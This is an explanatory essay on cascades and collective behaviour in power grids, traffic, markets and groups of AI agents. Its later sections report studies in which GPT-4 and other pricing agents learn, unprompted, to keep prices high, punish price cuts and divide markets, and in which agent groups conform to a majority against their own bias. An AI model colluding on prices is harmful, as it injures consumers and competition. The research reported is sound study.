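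A grid that passes the test can still fail after a large shock. If a generator sends 0.9 through a single line with a capacity of 1, the angle across the line is 64°. At 116° the line again carries 0.9, and beyond that it carries less. A shock that takes the generator past 116° will therefore make it speed up and fall out of step, even though the state at 64° is stable.

### A new line that destabilises the grid

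In 2012 Dirk Witthaut and Marc Timme found that adding a line to a power grid can stop its generators from staying in step. This is a version of Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

Adding a line to a grid can make it fail the test. Suppose consumer A, generator B, consumer C and generator D are connected in a row. A uses 0.9 units of power, B produces 1.8, C uses 1.8 and D produces 0.9. Each of the three lines can carry 1 unit and carries 0.9, so the grid passes. If a fourth line, also with a capacity of 1, is added from D to A, part of D's power goes to A and C has to draw more from B. The linear equations give 0.225 on the new line and 1.125 on the line from B to C, which is over its capacity, so the grid fails.

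The full equations have no steady state either. If the new line carried only 0.1, the angle across the line from B to C would be 90° and the angles across the other two old lines would be 53° each. The angle across the new line would then be 53 − 90 + 53 = 16°, which would drive 0.28 through it instead of 0.1. The angles determine how much the new line carries, so no operator chooses it.

*Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks* (2015) also finds the paradox in a larger model, a network with the layout of the British grid. *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that demonstrated it in an AC circuit, a decade after it was first predicted. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) makes the theory a practical design tool by giving a way to predict whether a proposed line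 will help or hinder, without solving the whole network again for each candidate.

These models treat the voltage at each point as constant. The coupling strength K is proportional to the product of the voltages at the two ends of a line, so a higher voltage in the models would make it easier for generators to stay in step. In Spain, however, high voltage caused generators to disconnect.

### The Iberian blackout

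ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025. The panel concluded that many interacting factors led to a rapid rise in voltage and a cascade of disconnections (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing any work. Equipment lowers the nearby voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it supplies reactive power. Most large wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives a ratio of about 0.2 for a typical setting, so when such plants cut output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 MVAr less reactive power and the voltage rises.

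The grid had already been unsteady that morning. Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth, first within Iberia and then between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Operators connected more lines and reduced the flow to France. This damped the swings, but it also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Albustami and Taha's account of the full report give the rest of the sequence:

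| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW more begins to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France and Morocco open |

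The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr when they disconnected. Losing this raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. A relay here is a device that cuts off equipment when the voltage it measures exceeds a set value. Albustami and Taha express the condition for the next relay to operate as

S × Q / (n × h) > 1,

where Q is the lost absorption, S the voltage rise per unit of Q at the next plant, n the ratio of that plant's transformer, and h the margin left before its relay operates. This is a feedback gain with a threshold. Each disconnection uses up some of the margin at the other plants, so the next one needs less of a push.

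### Protections that worked and protections that didn't

Some of the protections worked as intended. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off consumers when the frequency drops, operated correctly on the transmission grid, but it is designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off consumers tends to raise the voltage further. In a simulation by Albustami and Taha, load shedding raised voltages at the plants to 31% above normal, and the remaining plants disconnected. The protection on the lines to France disconnected Iberia once it had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, which had no significant disturbance.

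The Granada overvoltage relay operated as set, on the 220 kV side of its transformer, while the 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. But ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Nobody knows whether some others did, because their owners told the panel that they had no recordings of the fault, according to passages of the report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026).

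As in the AWS outage, devices that protected individual pieces of equipment removed capacity the whole system needed. The relays are still needed because they prevent high voltage from destroying expensive transformers and inverters.

### Why the checks missed it

Digital Substation notes that the operators had calculated that the grid could survive the loss of any single component that morning. This type of calculation removes one component, works out the new steady state, and checks the flows and voltages on the transmission grid. It doesn't include the settings of relays inside the plants, so it can't show that one disconnection will cause another.

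The Spanish operator had also considered whether it had enough generators to control the voltage. One in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and another replaced it overnight. After security assessments in the morning, the operator decided that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of workshop slides on the panel's first report. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled for that day than for any other day of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for this review, so readers should treat its emphasis on the operator's decisions with some caution. The panel included a member from the Spanish operator, although experts from unaffected countries led it.

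Some of the running generators did not control the voltage as planned. Several conventional plants often missed their reactive power targets, and the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond. Reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

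The voltage in Granada rose by 16–17 kV in about a minute, and even with hindsight the panel's steady-state models account for only 3–4 kV of this. So probably nobody could have predicted the details of the cascade that morning, but the general danger was foreseeable. EPRI describes repeated overvoltages and disconnections in earlier years, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that the Spanish operator had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for approval.

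Albustami and Taha later reproduced the main sequence on a test grid with 2,000 connection points. When renewable output fell, a first plant disconnected, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the area separated from its neighbours 4.1 seconds after the first disconnection. In Spain, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first Badajoz disconnection. When the simulated plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio, none disconnected. The simulation is good evidence about the mechanism but not a prediction, because they had added a surplus of reactive power and set one plant just below its limit to resemble the conditions in the report. Even with these adjustments, the wrong plant disconnected first.

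The role of inertia, which solar plants normally lack, is also disputed. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (Wang, Montanari and Motter, 2026) argues that more inertia would have helped to contain the disturbance. In the paper's simulation, quadrupling Iberia's inertia slowed the spread of the disturbance to 36% of its original speed. The panel concluded that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised. The panel's case is stronger, because the simulation starts after 1,916 MW has disconnected and so doesn't test whether inertia could have stopped the voltage cascade. Even in the simulation, quadrupling inertia reduced the average frequency deviation by only 9%.

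### Disturbances in a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, so when the lead car in a long line slows briefly, the disturbance passes down the line. The line is string stable if the disturbance does not grow from one car to the next. If each car instead enlarges it by 10%, a dip of 1 metre per second at the front becomes about 6.7 metres per second after 20 cars (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). No single driver would notice anything odd, because each car slows only 10% more than the one ahead.

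We can calculate the gain from the controller's rule. A simple one sets the car's acceleration to

a(gap − Tv) + b(u − v),

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car in front, T the time gap it tries to keep, and a and b how strongly it corrects errors in distance and speed. Working out the response to disturbances of every frequency shows that the line is string stable if

aT² + 2bT ≥ 2.

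With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 (in units of metres and seconds), the cars must stay at least 2 seconds apart. At a gap of 1 second, the gain reaches about 1.1 for a disturbance that repeats every 31 seconds. Disturbances that repeat more often than once every 19 seconds still die away, so a short test with quick taps on the brakes would not reveal the problem. A real controller also takes time to react, which makes stability harder.

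### Tests on real cars

Manufacturers don't publish their controllers, so researchers have to measure them. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) fitted a model to the responses of a 2015 luxury electric car driven behind another vehicle. The model was string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances. It could still damp some disturbances in lines of cars of moderate length, as the calculation above would suggest.

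Gunter and a larger team then tested seven 2018 model-year cars from two manufacturers in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019). They collected data over more than 1,200 miles of driving and found that all seven systems were string unstable. For one model, they confirmed this with a line of several cars. Predicting the behaviour of many cars from that of one therefore worked well here, and it indicated that these systems could cause traffic jams. The sample was small, however, and controllers may have changed since.

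Human drivers can also create jams without any obstacle. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a 230-metre circular track at about 30 km/h. Small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam moved backwards round the circle. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) repeated this on a 260-metre track with 21 or 22 cars. Waves formed again, and controlling the speed of just one car damped them.

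Unlike cars driving in a circle, cars on a motorway change lanes and join or leave the traffic. In November 2022, a research consortium put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the test site, where almost 300 cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The controlled cars were expected to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

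*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports results for only one of these cars, which had its own controller design. Driving in one of four lanes, the car reduced speed oscillations and speed differences among the vehicles around it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how the hundred cars affected the motorway as a whole. Nobody can repeat the same rush hour without them, and with so few controlled cars, their effect is hard to separate from ordinary daily variation.

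### Limits, switching and relays

The calculations for cars and generators both use linear equations, in which twice the disturbance produces twice the response, but real equipment has limits. If a line of cars is travelling at 30 metres per second and the lead car slows by 5, a gain of 1.1 per car gives a calculated slowdown of 34 for the twentieth car behind it, which is more than its original speed. In practice the car would stop, and some cruise-control systems switch off before then and leave the driver to brake. In Albustami and Taha's test grid, 5 of the 12 conventional generating units in the affected area were already absorbing as much reactive power as they could before the voltage rise began, so they could do nothing more to hold it down.

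Switching causes a different problem, because the equations change whenever a plant disconnects. With 26 plants that can each be on or off, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations. An engineer may know the exact equations for every combination and still not know which combinations the grid will pass through.

Whether a disturbance spreads through a grid depends on the relays that disconnect plants, and an analysis of small disturbances misses their effect. Suppose that ten plants can tolerate voltage rises of just under 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kV, and that each disconnection raises the voltage at all the others by 1 kV. A rise of 0.9 kV disconnects no plants, so the grid seems stable. A rise of 1 kV disconnects the first plant, which brings the total rise to 2 kV and disconnects the second, and so on until all ten are disconnected. If the second plant could tolerate 2.5 kV, the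 cascade would end after one disconnection. The average tolerance would be almost the same, so the cascade could not have been predicted from macroscopic variables of that kind.

A full simulation can include limits and relays, but it needs a separate run for each possible event and set of conditions. Albustami and Taha developed a faster method, which calculates how much of each relay's margin an event would use. In simulations of 185 events on four test grids, it flagged all 55 that caused further disconnections and wrongly flagged five others. It predicted the first disconnection to within 45 milliseconds, but overestimated how far the cascade then spread.

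These results assume the operator knows the voltage at each relay. When Albustami and Taha allowed for a small measurement error, the method could still certify 110 of the 185 events as safe. With measurements from the transmission grid alone, which are often all a control room has, it could not certify any.

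## What happens when algorithms compete with one another?

When algorithms compete, the best move for each one depends on what the others do, so a rule that works for one can fail once many use it. Particles don't have this problem because they have no goals. Physicists have solved one simple model of this competition, though only after simulations had shown the answer. In real markets, theory had shown that sudden crashes and artificially high prices were possible, but not when they would happen or which programs would cause them.

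### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur described the basic difficulty in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). In his example, 100 people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar called El Farol. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because they all go if they expect the bar to be quiet and all stay away if they expect a crowd.

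Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent always used whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60 in every experiment. Arthur reasoned that if most of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a while, few people would come, which would improve the record of rules that forecast low numbers. This works only if the agents have different rules. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) concludes that diverse beliefs are necessary for efficient sharing in such systems.

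Arthur could not turn the explanation into a proof. The explanation also doesn't give the size of the fluctuations, which determines how many evenings are too crowded.

### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang made the problem simple enough for physicists to analyse with the minority game, which they introduced in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win a point. In a magnet, by contrast, each atom tends to align with the majority.

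Players know only which side won in each of the last M rounds. There are 2ᴹ such histories, and a strategy is a table that lists a choice for each one. With M = 3, there are 8 histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random and in each round uses the one that would have won most often so far.

On average, half the players choose each side. The more uneven the split, the fewer players win, so the typical deviation from half is the macroscopic variable that matters. If all N players tossed a coin, this deviation would be √N/2, or about 5 for 101 players.

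Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated games with 11 to 1,001 players and two strategies each. They found that the variance of the split, divided by N, depends almost entirely on one control parameter, the number of histories per player:

α = 2ᴹ/N.

When α is small, players herd. The first time a history occurs, they split roughly evenly. Suppose side A wins. Every strategy that chose A for this history gains a point, so the next time it occurs, any player with at least one such strategy tends to use it. Only players whose strategies both choose B, about a quarter of the group, still choose B. With 101 players, about 76 choose A, a deviation of 25 from an even split instead of 5. Side B wins, the scores are level again, and the cycle restarts.

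A longer memory weakens the herding, because a strategy's score depends on its record over many histories. Adding one point to a score changes the choice of only about one player in √(2ᴹ), so a win moves roughly N/√(2ᴹ) players. Chance alone moves about √N players. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1/√α, which explains why N and M matter only through α.

*Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* reports that when each player has two strategies, the group does worse than it would by tossing coins if α is below about 0.2. The phase transition comes at about 0.34, where coordination is also near its best. Below the transition, competition among the players removes any pattern their strategies could use, so nobody wins more than half the time in the long run. Above it, some patterns remain, and some players do better than chance. With 101 players, α is 0.32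 for M = 5 and 0.63 for M = 6, so the change should come between these two values of M, as it does in Savit and colleagues' simulations.

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina derived the threshold in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, using methods developed for disordered magnets, in which the couplings between atoms are random but fixed. A player's choice between two strategies is like an atom's choice between up and down, and the random strategy tables correspond to the couplings. Challet and colleagues showed that the players' learning minimises a measure of how predictable the winning side is from the history, much as a cooling magnet minimises its energy.

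They then had to average the result over all possible draws of strategies. The replica method does this by calculating for n copies of the system with the same draws and extrapolating to n = 0. By this calculation, the predictability reaches zero at α = 0.3374. For S strategies per player, *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* gives a threshold of about S/2 − 0.66, so with three strategies it rises to 0.84.

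The derivation uses only the rules of the game, but it did not predict the threshold in advance. *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* had already found it numerically, at about 0.34. Below the threshold, the outcome also depends on the strategies' starting scores.

Challet and colleagues found another difference from ordinary mean-field theory. The players ignore how their own choices affect the result. When they account for this effect, they settle into much more even splits, even though each player's effect is only about 1/√N of the total imbalance in a large group.

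### Language models and a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used small language models in place of strategy tables. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that can serve C of them, with C from 1 to 6. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each sees recent demand as a row of digits and assigns probabilities to the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all digits up to C, which gives the model's forecast q that there will be room. The agent then makes a request with probability

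pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. Agents that request score a point if demand stays within capacity, and agents that hold back score a point if it doesn't.

Johnson compared five versions. In the simplest, agents use no forecast and request with probability C/7. The other four add learning, which adjusts p, a mixture of different models, or both. The last also sorts the agents into groups. Johnson calculated the results for the simplest version and for the one in which identical models learn. The three versions with different models ran for 500 rounds from each of 20 random seeds at every capacity.

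Agents with different models and learning overloaded the resource more often than the coin-tossers when capacity was below about half the number of agents. Above half, they almost never did. The crossover was in about the same place with 11 and 15 agents. At a capacity of 1, the grouped agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while coin-tossers would do so in 26%.

Grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of 2. The seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one, so they seldom all moved together. Johnson's code specified how agents gain loyalty to a group and when they leave it, so the agents did not form these groups by themselves. Johnson leaves open whether real devices would do anything similar.

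The near-absence of overload at high capacity is less impressive than it sounds, because the grouped agents left capacity unused. Their average demand stayed at around three or four even when there was room for more. Coin-tossers aim to use all the capacity, so they exceed a capacity of 6 in (6/7)⁷, or 34%, of rounds. Johnson also reports that some agents profit from scarcity. At a capacity of 1, agents that follow their forecasts won 84% of the time. Since 91.5% of rounds were overloaded, at least about nine in ten of those wins must have come from holding back, not from getting the resource.

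Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) as evidence that larger models don't solve the problem. In groups of four with a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin-tossers. Mori and Johnson warn that other conditions may have differed too, such as the personalities that the prompts assigned. Personality can matter more than size. In groups of three large models with a capacity of 1, overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones.

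The coin-tossing baseline is also a questionable standard, because the prompts told the agents to score as many points as possible, not to avoid overload. Suppose all four request with the same probability p, and none can gain by changing it. The chances of winning by requesting and by holding back must then be equal:

(1 − p)²(1 + 2p) = p³.

This gives p = 0.65 and an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to the result expected of self-interested players, and only the larger ones were clearly worse. In a larger test, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another. Mori and Johnson report that attendance hovered slightly above the threshold.

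### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines trading that day in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, which the paper quotes, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When traders quickly resell the contracts they buy from such a program, they add to the volume, which can make the program sell faster.

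The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover. The disruption lasted longer in other securities, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

Economists had predicted that something like this could happen. Huang and Wang showed in 2008 that a burst of selling can crash a market without any bad news. Always being ready to buy is costly, so dealers keep too little capacity to absorb a large sale. This fits the data well, since the combined holdings of the short-term traders who normally absorb such sales never exceeded 6,000 contracts. A 2007 model by Pierre-Olivier Weill predicted that these traders would not add to their holdings while prices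 fell, but they did. Neither model could predict when a crash would come.

The cause of the crash is still disputed, especially the role of high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. In the 2011 version of their study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the later version, they emphasise that these traders followed the same pattern as on the previous three days, whereas slower market makers changed theirs. Both findings can be true, because a trading rule that is harmless on ordinary days can amplify a crash without changing.

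Others question the official account of the large sale. The data company Nanex argued that none of the seller's orders were for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were. They suggest that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same shares may have broken down. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing fake sell orders that contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

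### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The two Amazon programs that pushed up the price of a book followed fixed rules. Competition authorities worry more about programs that learn to avoid competing. A standard test market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make, shows why avoiding competition could be profitable. If the firms compete, each charges $1.47 and earns $22.29 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of $1.92, each earns $33.75. A firm that then cuts its price to $1.66 earns $41.17 per period until its rival responds. Compared with keeping the monopoly price, it gains $7.42 once and loses $11.46 in each period that both firms compete again, so a credible threat of retaliation can keep prices high.

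Economists worked out this logic decades ago, but their theory allows almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels. It therefore can't predict which price a particular pair of programs will reach.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested competing pricing programs in 2020 using Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price, given recent prices. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates the table from the result. Without being told to, two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and punished price cuts with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. But learning took a very long time, and later studies found that the result depends on how much the programs experiment and how similar they are.

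Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern suggests weaker competition, but the study was observational and doesn't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

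### Language models that set prices

Language models can arrive at high prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the test market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. They ran 21 trials with each of two prompts, one that repeated the importance of profit and one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly with the first. A later version of the paper reports similar results for GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them.

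Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by resetting trials to an earlier point and replacing an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so mentions of price wars in its plan do influence its pricing. They are probably not the whole explanation, since they appeared in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans.

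Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In this market, theory guarantees that two programs will end up with prices close to cost if both learn well enough that, in the long run, neither could have earned noticeably more by always replacing one of its prices with another. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard algorithms in all 28 pairings, and 25 ended in the competitive range.

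Whether language-model agents kept prices high depended on the information they received. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price. Whether they gave a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference. Testing the model and the prompt is therefore not enough to predict the price.

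Fish and colleagues had argued that competitors can easily exploit older pricing algorithms, and that language models avoid this weakness. Bichler and colleagues found an exception with one learning algorithm that also used its rival's prices. It priced just below the language model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model abandoned its high price, and both prices fell.

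Bichler and colleagues could predict the behaviour of the agents that received summaries. They built a surrogate, a statistical model of the agents that takes little compute to run. It favours recently profitable prices, rarely tries higher ones and changes its pricing pattern slowly. They fitted it to some runs and tested it on others. Its error in the final price was about 40% smaller than the best alternative's. They had added the slow change after noticing that an earlier version set prices too low, but they estimated the strength of this effect without using the test runs. The surrogate does not explain the behaviour of the agents that see their rival's prices and keep their own high.

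## Can one agent's responses predict a whole group of language models?

One agent's responses can predict a whole group's behaviour if the choice is simple and the group is well mixed. Researchers have measured how a single agent answers when it sees what others chose, calculated what a group of copies would do, and compared the result with real groups. The predictions matched the real groups well, even when a group stayed on an option its agents were biased against. But the agents in these experiments see so little information that researchers can measure their response to every input they might get, which is rarely possible in ordinary use.

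### One agent, asked many times

The first step is to measure the agent's response function. Suppose 50 copies of a model each support option A or B, and each sees a list of what the other 49 support. If the agents have no memory and the list is in random order, only the number of others who support A can systematically affect an agent's answer. This number ranges from 0 to 49, so 50 probabilities of answering A, one for each possible number, describe the agent completely. To estimate one of them, a researcher gives the model many lists with the same number of A's and counts how often it answers A. A thousand answers are enough to estimate a probability near one half to within about three percentage points.

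The second step is to calculate what the group does. Let m be the group's average opinion, which is +1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B, and let P(m) be the probability that an agent then chooses A. The agent's average answer is 2P(m) − 1. As in a magnet, a large group settles where this equals the average that its members respond to:

2P(m) − 1 = m.

Researchers can also simulate the group by drawing each answer at random from the measured probabilities. This needs no further calls to the model and shows how much the outcome depends on chance.

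### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in this way in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026. At each step, one agent received a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supported. It then had to reply with the option it wanted to support. The options were the letters k and z, which the researchers swapped at random to cancel out any preference for one letter. The prompt did not ask the agents to agree.

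For nine of the ten models, the response function was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

This is how an atom responds in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet when there is no bias. A single number, β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, therefore describes a language model in a group of a given size. If 60% of the group supports A, an agent with β = 2 chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority grows. With β = 0.8, the agent chooses A only 58% of the time, so the majority shrinks.

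In groups of 50, agents based on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those based on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Unanimity requires more than the β above 1 that makes a magnet take a side. Even when all the others support A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below 1 if

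β > ½ ln N,

which means a β of at least 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most of the models, β fell as the group got larger. The threshold rises with N, so the two cross at some group size, beyond which the time needed to reach unanimity grows exponentially. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the 2025 version of the study, this conclusion comes from the measured majority force, which was still well above the threshold. The only full run with 1,000 agents used GPT-4 Turbo.

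Passing the limit changes less than it may seem. At β = 1.7, the threshold for 30 agents, the calculation still puts about 96% of the group on one side. A group just above its limit therefore keeps a large majority, with a few dissenters who change from moment to moment. In one experiment, 150 Llama agents did break up into smaller and smaller groups, but only because the experimenters divided any group that wasn't unanimous after ten rounds. (The "human scale" in the title refers to the 150 to 300 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships, which has little to do with unanimity about a letter.)

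Poor counting doesn't explain why some models followed the majority only weakly. When asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, yet it did not follow the majority even in groups of 20. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so their limits are weak evidence about the agents companies use today.

### Groups stuck against their own bias

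People seldom ask agents to choose between meaningless letters. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few harmless, such as pizza or pasta. To describe these choices, the response function needs a second number, h, which measures the bias towards one of the opinions and is added to m.

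Like a magnet, a group with β above 1 can stay on the side that its bias opposes if the bias is weak enough. For β = 2, the bias must be below 0.27. By this criterion, groups of agents based on Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

One of these pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 90% started on the second, the group stayed there in nearly every run. But Gemma groups always ended up on "renewable energy" when the other option was "fossil fuels". Groups based on Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender pair either, so the outcome depends on both the model and the question.

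De Marzo and colleagues then tested the criterion on new runs. For each model, they picked 20 pairs at random and ran ten groups on each pair, 1,800 groups in all. Each group started with 95% of its agents on the side that the bias opposed. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

They also predicted how many stubborn agents it would take to change a group's mind. If zN agents who always support B join N ordinary ones, each ordinary agent sees an average opinion of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. The steady state is then

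m = tanh[β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)].

With β = 2 and no bias, it takes at least ten stubborn agents to switch a group of 50 from A to B. With a bias of 0.1 towards B, six are enough, and with the same bias towards A, it takes 15. In all three cases, the group stays on B after the stubborn agents leave, because even a bias of 0.1 towards A is too weak to bring it back.

To measure the tipping points, the researchers added up to 30 stubborn agents on one side, gradually removed them, and then did the same on the other side. The predicted and observed tipping points were close for all the models, although the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no typical error. In a separate test, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents on the gender pair, but even 225 had no lasting effect on their opinion of renewable energy.

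De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it is stuck on a different side from the one it reaches from an even split. Such a group is not necessarily doing anything harmful. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, writes that groups got stuck because early interactions created a false majority, but in the runs described above, the experimenters created the majority by choosing the starting opinions or adding stubborn agents. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to do the same, or a group would have to inherit a majority from earlier circumstances.

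The study also casts doubt on the earlier size limits. In three of the newer models, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, and the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups of these models may therefore get stuck more easily. The fall in β that De Marzo and colleagues found in 2025 does not occur in every model, and a response measured at one group size may not apply at another. All five prompt wordings that the researchers tried gave the same S-shaped curve, but β and h varied enough between them to move some pairs across the limit.

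### Would any smooth response fit the magnet equation?

De Marzo told Öz that every model in the first study followed the same mathematical law, with only one number changing. A sceptic could reply that this is nearly inevitable. The tanh curve is another form of the logistic curve, which statisticians routinely fit to yes-or-no choices. Because its slope and midpoint are adjustable, it will roughly match most responses that rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, whether or not the system producing them has anything in common with an atom.

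This is a good objection to treating the fit as a discovery about AI. The fit isn't quite inevitable, since GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to go against small majorities. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve did not rise steadily. For Llama 3 70B, tanh did not describe the curve well with two of the five prompts. Even so, a good fit is weak evidence of any deeper similarity to magnets.

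The predictions don't depend on that similarity, because the condition 2P(m) − 1 = m applies to any response function in a large well-mixed group. The 1,800 separate runs tested whether two numbers summarise an agent's responses accurately enough to predict what a group will do, and they did. This is useful, but not very surprising for agents that have no memory and see everyone else, because a run of such a group is just a long series of the queries that the response function describes. Mean-field theory, which fails for a magnet on a grid, is nearly exact here.

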